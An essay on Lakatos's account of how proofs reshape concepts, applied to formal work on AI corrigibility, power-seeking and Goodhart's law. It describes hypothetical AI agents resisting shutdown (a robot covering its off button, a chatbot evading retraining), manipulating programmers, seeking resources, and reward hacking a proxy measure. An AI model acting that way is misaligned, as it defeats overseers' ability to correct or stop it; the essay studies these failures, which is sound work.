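# Lakatos on how proofs change concepts, and the formal study of AI alignment

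## What were theorems about corrigibility, power-seeking and Goodhart's law meant to clarify?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. Several of its central ideas began as informal arguments. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept, and not to undermine, correction or shutdown by its developers. Power-seeking is the tendency, which some writers predict in very capable systems, to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever their final goal. Goodhart's law, from economics, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the measure.

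Since the mid-2010s, researchers have defined corrigibility, power-seeking and Goodhart's law mathematically and proved theorems about them, hoping to learn what the ideas mean and when they hold. The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos argued that proving a theorem can change the concepts in it, so these theorems may have changed the ideas they were meant to clarify. Whether they did depends on what people meant by the three terms beforehand.

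### Corrigibility

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give answers that users approve of, and discovers after release that it flatters them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives this example of a goal that developers specified wrongly. The company could try to change the goal, but a chatbot that pursued approval and could foresee the change would expect less approval afterwards, so it would have a reason to prevent the change.

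Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made the argument in general form. An agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it if it goes on maximising that quantity, so by default it has an incentive to resist any change of goal. This holds even if the agent understands perfectly well that its programmers meant to give it a different one. The paper's answer was to ask for agents of another kind, which would do at least the following:

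1. tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off;
2. refrain from manipulating or deceiving the programmers;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when these break, or at least report the breakage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct them or shut them down, even while they modify themselves or build new systems.

A corrigible version of the flattering chatbot would let the company retrain it. It would not try to avoid retraining by pretending that it had stopped flattering people, or pass its work to a second chatbot that the company had no access to.

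The words "at least" make this a wish list rather than a definition. Soares and colleagues ultimately wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", and admitted that they were nowhere near formalising this. They were dissatisfied with adding penalties for deception to an agent's goal, because the agent would then look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties didn't cover. They remarked that nobody fixes a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never had the incentive to resist. So the idea of 2015 had two parts, a set of behaviours and an explanation of why an agent would show them, and mathematics might capture either one without the other.

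### Power-seeking

The argument that capable systems would resist shutdown is older than the word "corrigibility". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; printed 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, was a chess robot. He reasoned that a robot plays no more chess once it is switched off, so it will rate any action that leads to its being off very low and act to avoid that outcome. It will also try to get matter, energy and computing time, because they all help it play more or better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Omohundro assumed that such a robot acts as if it had a utility function, which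 is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He defended the assumption by describing what happens to agents without one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some things make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for many different final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such things: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. Even a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited matter and remove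 threats to itself.

Bostrom hedged the thesis in several places. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken the available resources may gain nothing by trying to expand. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody calls that a drive. He left the quantity vague, however, writing "almost any" agent when introducing the thesis and "many" in the thesis itself. He gave no way of counting goals in either case, so it is hard to say what evidence would show the thesis to be false.

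*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) identifies a second imprecision in the thesis by splitting it into two claims: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, and that agents would actually pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because fairness and other people's welfare matter to Thorstad too. This is a good objection to an argument that considers one goal at a time. It is weaker against an agent whose utility function already includes everything it cares about, but what that agent would pursue depends heavily on what the function contains, which the thesis doesn't specify.

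### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, remarked about monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Governments had seen certain measures of the money supply move with incomes or inflation, and had set targets for those measures to control the economy. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, whichever measure the authorities picked soon lost its relationship to the things they cared about. McIntyre (2000) cites a reference work's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. Once a rule covers one kind of asset, business can move to a kind outside the rule.

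The better-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving Ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities, she wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre notes that she was following an earlier article by Keith Hoskin. Her claim is much wider than Goodhart's because it applies to any measure, from exam results to hospital waiting times, while his requires a regularity between two quantities and an authority that relies on it. McIntyre's own gloss is wider still, comparing the law to the uncertainty principle in physics on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it, whether or not anyone has set a target.

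In monetary policy, Goodhart's law described what happens when bankers react to a policy, but in AI it came to cover cases where nobody is reacting to one. Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly instead of playing chess. The problem comes entirely from the gap between the count and the wins it stands for. Researchers now call such behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in reward while doing badly by the intended one. Omohundro thought the problem would go away if designers wrote the utility function in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That is true, but writing such a function is the hard part. By 2018 Goodhart's law had spread from monetary policy to machine learning without the help of any theorem,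 and Manheim and Garrabrant were using the term for several distinct failures in which people optimize a useful metric so far that optimizing it further is useless or harmful.

### Deconfusion

Three of the corrigibility paper's four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had been working on AI risk since long before the subject was respectable. The closing discussion of its first research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, includes a part headed "Toward a Formal Understanding of the Problem". A few years later the institute gave the name "deconfusion" to what it hoped to gain from such understanding. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explained the term as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting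 nonsense".

Soares thought early talk about AI risk was muddled in the way that talk about infinity once was. A ten-year-old may ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 understood infinity little better. A student today can understand it without being any cleverer than they were, because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts that anyone can learn. Soares gave "we could just unplug it" as an example of muddled thinking about AI. The research was meant to clear up such muddles so that later developers could see the problem properly, not to provide a blueprint for a safe machine.

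The 2018 statement uses an example from the history of science to explain why theorems would help. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism, but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed its content in a few equations, which other people could then use and build on. On this view, researchers who state an intuition formally can convey it accurately to others and also find where it was wrong. Thorstad argues that theorists turned to proofs about power-seeking for a more practical reason, because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled members of his audiences standing up, red in the face, to object to the self-protective chess robot.

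The two historical examples do not support the programme equally well. Maxwell's equations had to agree with Faraday's experiments, but in 2015 nobody had a superintelligent agent whose behaviour could show that a definition of corrigibility was mistaken. Infinity is the closer parallel, since no experiment settled that either, but it is a less comfortable one because Cantor's mathematics does not answer the child's question as the child asked it. It removes the confusion by replacing the single notion of infinity that caused it with two sorts of infinite number, one for the size of a collection and one for position in an ordering. Adding eight to the smallest infinite size changes nothing, while putting eight more items after an endless queue gives a new ordering. Subtracting infinity from both sides is no longer a legitimate step.

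### A cleaning robot

The theorems share a small vocabulary, which one example can introduce. A cleaning robot starts in a hall with a button that turns it off. It can walk past the button, in which case a caretaker presses it half the time, or it can cover the button so that nobody can press it. If the robot is still on, it reaches a corridor, then enters either the kitchen or the study and stays there.

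The hall, the corridor, the two rooms and "off" are the states. This kind of model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, for instance "walk past the button, then clean the kitchen". A reward function assigns a number to each state, and theorists model the agent as maximising the total over time. The robot earns 10 on reaching the kitchen, 4 on reaching the study, and 0 in every other state, including "off".

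Because the caretaker may or may not press the button, each policy has an expected value, which is the average of its possible total rewards weighted by their probabilities. Walking past the button and then cleaning the kitchen has an expected value of half of 10 plus half of 0, or 5. Covering the button and then cleaning the kitchen has an expected value of 10. No other policy does as well, so a robot that maximises expected reward covers the button, and saying that it "wants" to stay on is shorthand for this calculation.

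The same robot illustrates Goodhart's law. Suppose the owner cannot measure cleanliness and instead rewards the weight of dirt collected. The study is full of potted plants, which the robot can knock over and sweep up, so the study earns 12 by weight and the kitchen still earns 10. The best policy under the new reward takes the robot to the study, which earns only 4 under the reward the owner intended.

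Even this small model leaves out some of what people care about. It doesn't record how the robot reached the corridor. A caretaker might care a lot whether the robot covered the button or was merely lucky, but a reward function defined only on these states gives both cases the same reward. The modeller can fix this by splitting the corridor into two states, one for each history, but has to decide what to represent before proving anything.

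A theorem about any of the three ideas needs a definition, and the definition that makes the theorem provable may not be the idea people began with. Soon after the four-part list in the corrigibility paper, Soares and colleagues turn to an agent with a shutdown button, which they present as "a small, formalized model" of the wider subject. They call the task of designing such an agent the shutdown problem, and stress that they have no plan to attach buttons to real machines. Eleven years later Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the four-part list as the original statement of the shutdown problem, then sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of control as beyond the scope of the paper. Nobody made a mistake in the mathematics, but "the shutdown problem" now names both one example of corrigibility and the whole, so a reader of a proof about the button has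 to work out how much of the original list it covers.

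## How do proofs and counterexamples change a concept in Lakatos's account?

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) treated shifts of meaning like the one in "the shutdown problem" as a normal part of mathematics. He showed how they come about by following one conjecture about solid shapes through more than a century of attempts to prove it. The article was the first of four, which became a book in 1976, two years after his death. The article is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters argue about the conjecture, often in the words of real mathematicians whom the footnotes identify. The pupils contradict one another and change sides, so a pupil's remark isn't necessarily Lakatos's opinion.

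Lakatos argued against a view he called formalism, which identifies mathematics with finished formal systems. On that view, a definition is only an abbreviation, and how people came to adopt it is of no mathematical interest.

### Euler's conjecture and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Let V be the number of its vertices (corners), E the number of its edges and F the number of its faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square pyramid also gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed this pattern in 1750, and after testing it on prisms, pyramids and other shapes, he conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron. Lakatos calls a shape "Eulerian" if it fits the formula.

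The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face.
2. Stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Faces and edges may change shape, but the surface has lost only one face, so if the conjecture is true V − E + F must now be 1. A cube becomes a flat network with 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces.
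3. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's network now has 17 edges and 10 triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
4. Take the triangles away one at a time. Some disappear when you rub out one edge, which costs the network an edge and a face. Others disappear when you rub out two edges and the vertex between them, which costs it a vertex, two edges and a face. The total doesn't change in either case.

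At the end a single triangle remains, whose total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. So the total for the flat network was also 1, and the total for the original polyhedron was 2.

The pupil Delta thinks that the proof turns the conjecture into a theorem. The teacher claims only that it breaks the conjecture into smaller conjectures, or lemmas. These are that any polyhedron can be flattened once it has lost a face, that each new diagonal makes a new face, and that triangles can be removed in only two ways. A critic can now attack several statements instead of one.

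Gamma objects to the last step because removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes no edge or vertex with it. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof while the cube still satisfies the conjecture. The teacher repairs the step by allowing only triangles on the boundary to be removed. Gamma then finds an order of removal in which the eighth of the cube's ten triangles takes two edges and no vertex with it and splits the network in two. In the last version of the lemma, the teacher claims only that some suitable order exists. This claim is much less obvious than the original lemma, and Lakatos credits its first proof to H. Reichardt in 1941.

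### Four shapes that break the formula

A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. The class finds several, of which these four do most of the work:

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cube (a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it) | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Crested cube (a small cube sitting on the top face of a larger one) | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
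| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The part of the large cube's top around the small cube is a single ring-shaped face, so the crested cube has only 11 faces. The cylinder has three faces (its top, bottom and curved side), two circular edges and no corners.

Simon Lhuilier published the first three in 1812–13, soon after Cauchy's proof. The idea for the hollow cube came from a friend's mineral collection, which included a translucent crystal with an opaque one inside it.

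### Four ways to respond

Gamma responds with surrender, arguing that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten, so the class should drop the conjecture and try something completely different. The logic is sound, but surrender also discards the proof. The proof works for cubes, pyramids and many other shapes, and someone who gives up at this point never learns what those shapes have in common.

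Delta defends the conjecture by denying that the counterexamples are real polyhedra, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. The hollow cube satisfies the definition "a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces", so Delta redefines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons. The hollow cube then counts as two polyhedra, one inside the other. Another pupil, Alpha, responds with two triangular pyramids that share an edge. They form one connected surface with a total of 3, so Delta adds that exactly two polygons must meet at each edge. Delta excludes the picture frame by requiring that through every point in space some plane should cut the polyhedron in a single polygon. No plane does this for points in the hole of the frame. Delta then excludes the cylinder by requiring that an edge have two vertices.

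Alpha suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. That would end the argument but make the conjecture worthless. Lakatos is satirizing arguments that were really made. Ernest de Jonquières used Delta's arguments against the hollow cube and the frame in papers he read to the French Academy in 1890.

Beta prefers exception-barring, which means accepting the counterexamples and limiting the conjecture to cases that seem safe. Beta first lists three kinds of exception, claiming that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure", the last of which rules out the joined pyramids. The teacher objects that such a list contains only the exceptions somebody has happened to find. Lhuilier and the editor of his journal thought his list was complete, but twenty years later another mathematician noticed that it left out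 the joined pyramids. Beta's list is also incomplete, because the crested cube is a counterexample with none of the three features.

Beta therefore retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This restriction is too narrow. Pushing the top vertex of an octahedron down into its body makes the shape non-convex, but it still has 6 vertices, 12 edges and 8 triangular faces, so the formula still holds. The restriction may also let in a counterexample, since a cylinder is convex. And because Beta chose convexity without examining the proof, the restriction doesn't explain why the formula should hold for these shapes and fail for others.

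Rho's method, monster-adjustment, is to redescribe the counterexample so that it obeys the formula. Rho applies it to a star-shaped solid that Johannes Kepler described in 1619 and called the "urchin". If its faces are twelve five-pointed stars, it has 12 vertices, 30 edges and a total of −6. Rho says that anyone who sees stars is imagining things, because the surface really consists of 60 ordinary triangles, with 90 edges and 32 vertices, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Rho treats the crested cube the same way, claiming that four hidden edges cross the ring and join the small cube's corners to the large cube's. If you count these edges, the total is 16 − 28 + 14 = 2.

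Alpha accepts both descriptions of the urchin, but asks why Rho admits only the one that saves the formula. The same question applies to Louis Poinsot, who showed in 1809 that the urchin breaks the formula. By 1858 he was counting its faces as triangles, and he announced that year that the formula holds for every polyhedron, including the star-shaped ones.

### Lemma-incorporation

The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that the counterexample violates and make that step a condition of the theorem. If you remove a face from the picture frame, you can't press the rest flat without tearing it, because of the hole. In general, a shape will lie flat with a face removed only if you could inflate the whole shape into a ball, and the frame inflates into a ring. The frame is therefore a counterexample to a lemma as well as to the conjecture. The teacher calls a polyhedron "simple"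 if it can be stretched flat once a face is removed, and restricts the conjecture to simple polyhedra. The hollow cube, the joined pyramids and the urchin aren't simple either, so one condition taken from the proof excludes shapes that Delta and Beta had to exclude one by one.

The crested cube is simple, however, and its total is still 3, so some other lemma must be false. Beta finds the fault in the step that draws diagonals. A single line from the inner edge of the ring to the outer edge leaves the ring in one piece, so it adds an edge without adding a face. Beta proposes requiring all faces to be triangles. The teacher replies that this is careless, because the step works for the cube, which has no triangular faces. The false assumption was that a diagonal always cuts a face in two. The teacher calls faces that satisfy this assumption "simply connected", and the theorem becomes that V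 − E + F = 2 for a simple polyhedron with simply connected faces.

Nobody was looking for this class of shapes when Euler made his conjecture. Both conditions that define the class are steps of Cauchy's argument, restated as properties a shape may or may not have. Lakatos calls such a concept proof-generated, and *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the book version, describes it as the "paramount new feature" of the improved conjecture.

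The cylinder is a harder counterexample because it refutes the theorem without refuting any lemma that the class has stated. With its bottom removed, the side and top will stretch flat. Its faces have no corners and therefore no diagonals, so it is vacuously true that every diagonal cuts a face in two. The cylinder thus meets both conditions, but its total is 1. Alpha, who invented the picture frame, first dismisses the cylinder as a joke, then claims that the proof had always assumed that each face has at least one diagonal. Lakatos calls such an unstated assumption a hidden lemma. Gamma answers that nobody had thought of the assumption until the cylinder appeared, and that people who say they had it in mind all along are rewriting history.

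The class eventually adds the condition that edges must end in vertices. This is almost the same as Delta's rule that an edge must have two vertices, which everyone had mocked as monster-barring, and the sceptical pupil Kappa asks what the difference is. Lambda answers that a suitable lemma has to come from the proof. A rule that every polyhedron has at least 17 edges would also exclude the cylinder, but Cauchy's argument depends on being able to draw diagonals, not on there being at least 17 edges. So you can't tell from a condition's wording alone which method produced it. The line between the methods also isn't sharp, since, as Beta points out, someone who bars exceptions after carefully studying the proof is doing almost the same thing as the teacher.

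Incorporating lemmas also has a drawback, because each new condition narrows the theorem. If the teacher had made the first version of the lemma about triangles a condition, the theorem would have covered only the tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces. Lakatos therefore recommends replacing the lemma with a better one and leaving the conjecture unchanged when a counterexample is local but not global.

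### One conjecture, several concepts

The new concept depends on which proof the class started from. Joseph Diez Gergonne's proof works only for polyhedra whose whole inside you could see through one face if that face were transparent. These include convex polyhedra and some with mild dents. Adrien-Marie Legendre's proof requires a point inside from which you can project the faces onto a surrounding sphere without overlaps, and still fewer shapes have one. As Lakatos has Beta say, these are proofs of different theorems, though textbooks described them as different proofs of Euler's theorem. Each theorem has its own extension, meaning the set of cases to which its central concept applies. For example, a badly dented polyhedron belongs to Cauchy's extension but not to Gergonne's.

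A proof can add cases to a concept as well as exclude them. Cauchy's argument doesn't need flat faces or straight edges, so it also works for a political globe, where the countries are faces and the borders are edges, provided no country is ring-shaped, as Italy is around San Marino. No one before Cauchy would have called a globe a polyhedron, and Cauchy didn't notice that his proof applied to one because he thought of the surface as solid rather than rubbery. August Crelle allowed bent faces in the 1820s, and several mathematicians allowed curved edges in the 1860s.

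"Simple polyhedron" is narrower than the old concept because it excludes the picture frame, which has flat faces and straight edges, and wider because it includes the globe, which has neither. The pupil Pi concludes that proof-generated concepts erase the naive ones rather than narrowing or widening them. On Pi's view, the theorem is no longer about polyhedra, and those who keep the word should remember that it now means something else. Cubes and pyramids are still included, but now because they can be flattened, whereas before it was because they looked like crystals.

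Another pupil, Zeta, wants to explain the excluded shapes. Two ordinary polyhedra have a combined total of 4. Gluing them together along one face each removes both faces. The vertices and edges around those faces merge in equal numbers, which cancel, so the new total is 2. If the two polyhedra are bent round and glued together in two places, four faces disappear, and the result is the picture frame, with a total of 0. In general, joining n polyhedra in this way gives V − E + F = 2 − 2(n − 1), and Euler's formula is the special case in which n is 1.

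With another term for ring-shaped faces, which adds 1 for each ring of the simplest kind, the formula gives 3 for the crested cube. The extended formula also explains why a shape can satisfy Euler's formula without meeting the teacher's conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a picture frame has no mitred corners, so that its front and back are each one complete ring. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame violates both of the teacher's conditions but still satisfies Euler's formula, because the hole subtracts 2 and the two rings add 2.

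### Concept stretching

Pi argues that the critics refuted Euler's conjecture by stretching the word "polyhedron". When Euler made the conjecture, people thought of polyhedra as convex solids, along with a few slightly dented ones. On Pi's account, the conjecture was true of those shapes, and Cauchy's proof had no gap. The critics then stretched the word to cover hollow cubes and picture frames, and so refuted a claim that nobody had made. They could do this because definitions like Legendre's, on which a polyhedron is any solid bounded by plane faces, covered far more than their authors realised. Pi therefore sees Delta's longer and longer definitions, which for most of the dialogue the class takes as shrinking the word to escape refutation, as attempts to say what everybody had originally meant.

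"All polyhedra are Eulerian" and "the picture frame is not Eulerian" are consistent until somebody extends the word "polyhedron" to include the picture frame. Pi's history is too neat, as Lakatos admits in a footnote. Kepler had counted star-shaped solids among the regular polyhedra long before Euler, though people later forgot about them. Past usage may not have settled whether the word applied, a condition philosophers call open texture.

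This kind of stretching goes unnoticed because everyone's usage changes together, and later readers take the old claim for an elementary blunder. Lakatos doesn't treat the stretching as cheating. Gamma concedes Pi's point but answers that the critics refuted the conjecture in a more interesting sense than Delta had imagined. If everybody had kept to Delta's usage, the conjecture would have stayed true, Cauchy's lemmas would have looked too obvious to mention, and no one would have had a reason to ask what makes a shape Eulerian.

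Kappa openly uses stretching to attack certainty, arguing that if you may stretch any word, you can refute any statement. To refute the class's best theorem, Kappa stretches the word "stretch" to cover flattening the two pyramids that share an edge while opening that edge into two. If that counts as stretching, the pair is simple and its faces are simply connected, but its total is 3. Gamma protests that this is tearing, but finds that only a stricter definition of "stretching" will rule it out, and tightening definitions was Delta's method. Kappa even makes two and two equal five, since two articles weighing two pounds each weigh five pounds when they arrive in a one-pound box.

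Another pupil, Theta, tries to set a limit at the point where stretching stops being "a tool of growth and becomes a tool of destruction". Theta would let critics stretch descriptive words such as "polyhedron", but not the words on which rational argument depends. In a footnote Lakatos reports that logicians more or less agreed on a short list of such logical words in the 1930s, though Alfred Tarski, who used the list to define logical truth, was unsure where the boundary lay. The boundary had moved before. Gamma stretched the word "all" by claiming that all the diagonals of a circle cut it in two, because a circle has none, and mathematicians have accepted that stretch. Pi mentions a different limit. Critics can go on stretching words for ever, but a given proof can be extended only so far. A proof that builds shapes up from vertices, for example, will never cover the cylinder.

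Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, objects that the distinction between logical and descriptive words doesn't help us decide when to stop stretching a concept. "Polyhedron" is descriptive, so Theta's rule would let someone declare that continuous functions are polyhedra and demand to know how many faces they have. Currie wants a way to tell interesting stretching from merely annoying stretching. The best criterion Currie can offer is that interesting stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which Currie calls "hardly a satisfactory answer". The objection is good, and Lakatos's pupils can answer it only by appealing to taste. Gamma calls some of the later additions to Euler's formula degeneration and suggests that mathematics should have critics, as literature does. Lakatos therefore explains how a concept changes but gives no test of whether the new concept is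 better.

### Two examples from analysis

Polyhedra are an old-fashioned subject, and Lakatos wanted to show that the same thing had happened in mathematics that every student now learns. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof about infinite sums of continuous functions, which are roughly those whose graphs have no jumps. If the sum settles down to a definite value at every point, he argued, then the function that results is continuous too. Currie gives the best-known counterexample, which Niels Henrik Abel noticed in the 1820s:

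sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous. Between −π and π the sum equals x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x nears π. At π every term is zero, so the sum is 0.

Abel responded by exception-barring. He restricted theorems of this kind to functions that can be written as power series, which are sums of the form a + bx + cx² + …. The restriction was safe, but Currie points out that it excluded many functions for which Cauchy's theorem holds. About twenty years later, Philipp Ludwig von Seidel went back to the proof.

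Cauchy's argument splits the infinite sum into its first n terms and a remainder. The first n terms are a finite sum of continuous functions, so their sum changes very little when x does. If n is large, the remainder is small. The whole sum therefore changes very little, which is what continuity requires. But the argument needs a single n that makes the remainder small at x and at all the points near x, and it doesn't show that there is one. In Abel's series, the closer x comes to π, the more terms you need before the remainder is small, and no single n is enough for all the points near π.

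Seidel's hidden lemma became the condition called uniform convergence. A series converges uniformly on an interval if, for any margin of error, there is one n after which the remainder stays within that margin at every point of the interval. Cauchy's theorem is true for such series. Abel's series still converges in the old sense, at each point separately, but the theorem no longer covers it.

Currie's account suggests that Seidel's condition separates exactly the cases where the theorem holds from those where it fails, which is too strong. Consider a sequence of graphs, each flat except for a spike of height 1 that gets narrower along the sequence as it slides towards zero. The limit is 0 at every point, so it is continuous, but the convergence isn't uniform because the spike never gets lower. As with the picture frame made of two rings, the condition identifies the cases the proof can handle,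 but the result is also true in some others.

Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* also lists Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set among its proof-generated concepts. The outer measure of a set of points on a line is roughly the smallest total length of intervals that cover it. A set E is measurable if, for any set A, the outer measure of A equals the outer measure of the part of A inside E plus that of the part outside. This looks nothing like the ordinary idea of having a length. It makes sense once you try to prove that the length of a whole is the sum of the lengths of its separate pieces, even when there are infinitely many, because the proof needs sets that split others in this way. In the book's second appendix, *The deductivist versus the heuristic approach* (2015 in a recent edition), Lakatos complains about textbooks that open with definitions that look "artificial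 and mystifyingly complicated" and leave out the failed proofs behind them.

### Disputes about the history

Lakatos called the dialogue a "rationally reconstructed" history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he later used the term to mean that a historian presents an episode as a series of reasonable responses to a problem, as the people involved saw it, and looks for social or psychological causes where that fails. The classroom discussion is certainly more reasonable than the actual history, since the pupils suspect Cauchy's lemmas within minutes, whereas by Lakatos's own account mathematicians took decades to start examining the proof.

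Some of the disagreement is over what Cauchy believed. Ernst Steinitz, an earlier historian of the subject, wrote that Cauchy knew of exceptions and deliberately limited his theorem to convex polyhedra. Lakatos replies that Cauchy never made this restriction. In an 1812 paper, Cauchy emphasised that Euler's formula holds for any polyhedron but restricted three other results to convex ones. This is good evidence for Lakatos's view, though he has to treat the phrase "convex surface" in Cauchy's original proof as loose wording.

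The history of uniform convergence is more complicated than the story of Cauchy, Abel and Seidel suggests. George Stokes arrived at a closely related idea at about the same time as Seidel. Karl Weierstrass made the concept central to analysis, though historians disagree about when he first had it. Lakatos later argued that Cauchy's number line, unlike the modern one, contained infinitely small quantities. If Cauchy meant that a series must also converge at points infinitely close to π, then Abel's series doesn't meet his requirement and never refuted his theorem. In that case Abel's counterexample is itself a product of concept stretching, since it depends on a later understanding of what a point is.

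Lakatos also held that mathematicians discovered the combined method of proofs and refutations only in the 1840s. Currie says that Lakatos does not explain in the book how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without it. Currie thinks Lakatos should have defended his rules on their merits and relied less on their agreement with history. Judged on its merits, the list of responses is still useful even if the dates are wrong.

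### Four questions for later cases

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the pattern has four stages: a conjecture, a rough proof, global counterexamples, and a return to the proof that turns the lemma that failed into a condition of the theorem. The theorems about corrigibility, power-seeking and Goodhart's law may not follow these stages in order, and some began with a definition rather than a conjecture. Four questions still allow a comparison with the polyhedron example.

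1. What result did the researchers want? Euler wanted a formula for all polyhedra. A researcher may want a guarantee that an agent will shut down, or a proof that no such guarantee exists, and these call for different definitions.

2. What counterexample or failed proof arose? It matters whether the counterexample refuted the original idea or only a step in the argument for it. If nothing went wrong, a change of definition needs some other explanation, such as mathematical convenience.

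3. Which response followed? The answer will usually be a matter of interpretation, because authors rarely announce that they are barring monsters, and because the same clause can come from a proof or from a wish to save the theorem.

4. Which cases entered or left the extension? A paper can keep the same word throughout while its extension changes, so the way to find out is to take particular cases, as the class did with the picture frame and the globe, and check whether the old concept and the new one both apply to them.

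## What happened to corrigibility when theorems were proved about it?

The first theorems about corrigibility did not use the four-part list. To have something to calculate with, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent has an ordinary utility function, U_N, which the programmers wrote but do not fully trust. Another function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task was to combine the two into a single function that would:

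1. make the agent shut down if the programmers press the button;
2. give it no reason to stop them pressing it;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself, or to get them to press it;
4. lead it to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise have it maximise U_N.

These five requirements already define a different concept. Accepting correction has become accepting shutdown, the ban on manipulation covers only the button, and the agent no longer has to repair safety measures. Only the requirement about successors is mostly unchanged. The requirements not to seek shutdown and to do the ordinary job well are new. The requirement to do the job well makes the problem hard, since a brick meets the other four.

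### Utility indifference

The simplest way to combine the functions is to give the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent then has an incentive to prevent the press if the amount is too small and to cause it if the amount is too large. Suppose the cleaning robot, which gets 10 for cleaning the kitchen, gets 3 for shutting down. It will give up a little utility to cover the button. If it gets 15 for shutting down, it will give up a little utility to have the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it may do something alarming enough to make the caretaker press it.

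Their remedy came from a co-author's earlier work. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts with a person in a room whose finger rests on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. For a very intelligent AI this is only a slight extra difficulty, because it can take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent, so that it would have no reason to bother. In the 2015 version, an agent that takes first action a and then sees the button pressed gets U_S plus a correction:

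f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here E[U_N | not pressed, a] is the average of U_N over the cases in which the agent does a and nobody presses. The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The pressed and unpressed cases are then worth the same to the agent, whatever it does first. The paper proves that such an agent shuts down when someone presses, and that beforehand it will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. For the cleaning robot, walking past the button is now worth 10 whether or not the caretaker presses.

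Soares and colleagues then found two problems with their own construction. One concerns successors. An agent writing software for heavy building machinery might need a few extra minutes to make the machines halt at a shutdown command. It will not take those minutes, however low U_S rates runaway machinery, because the correction cancels everything that happens if the button is pressed. A true U_N maximiser would not take time to add shutdown equipment, so neither will an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues saw this as a conflict between requirements 4 and 5. Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

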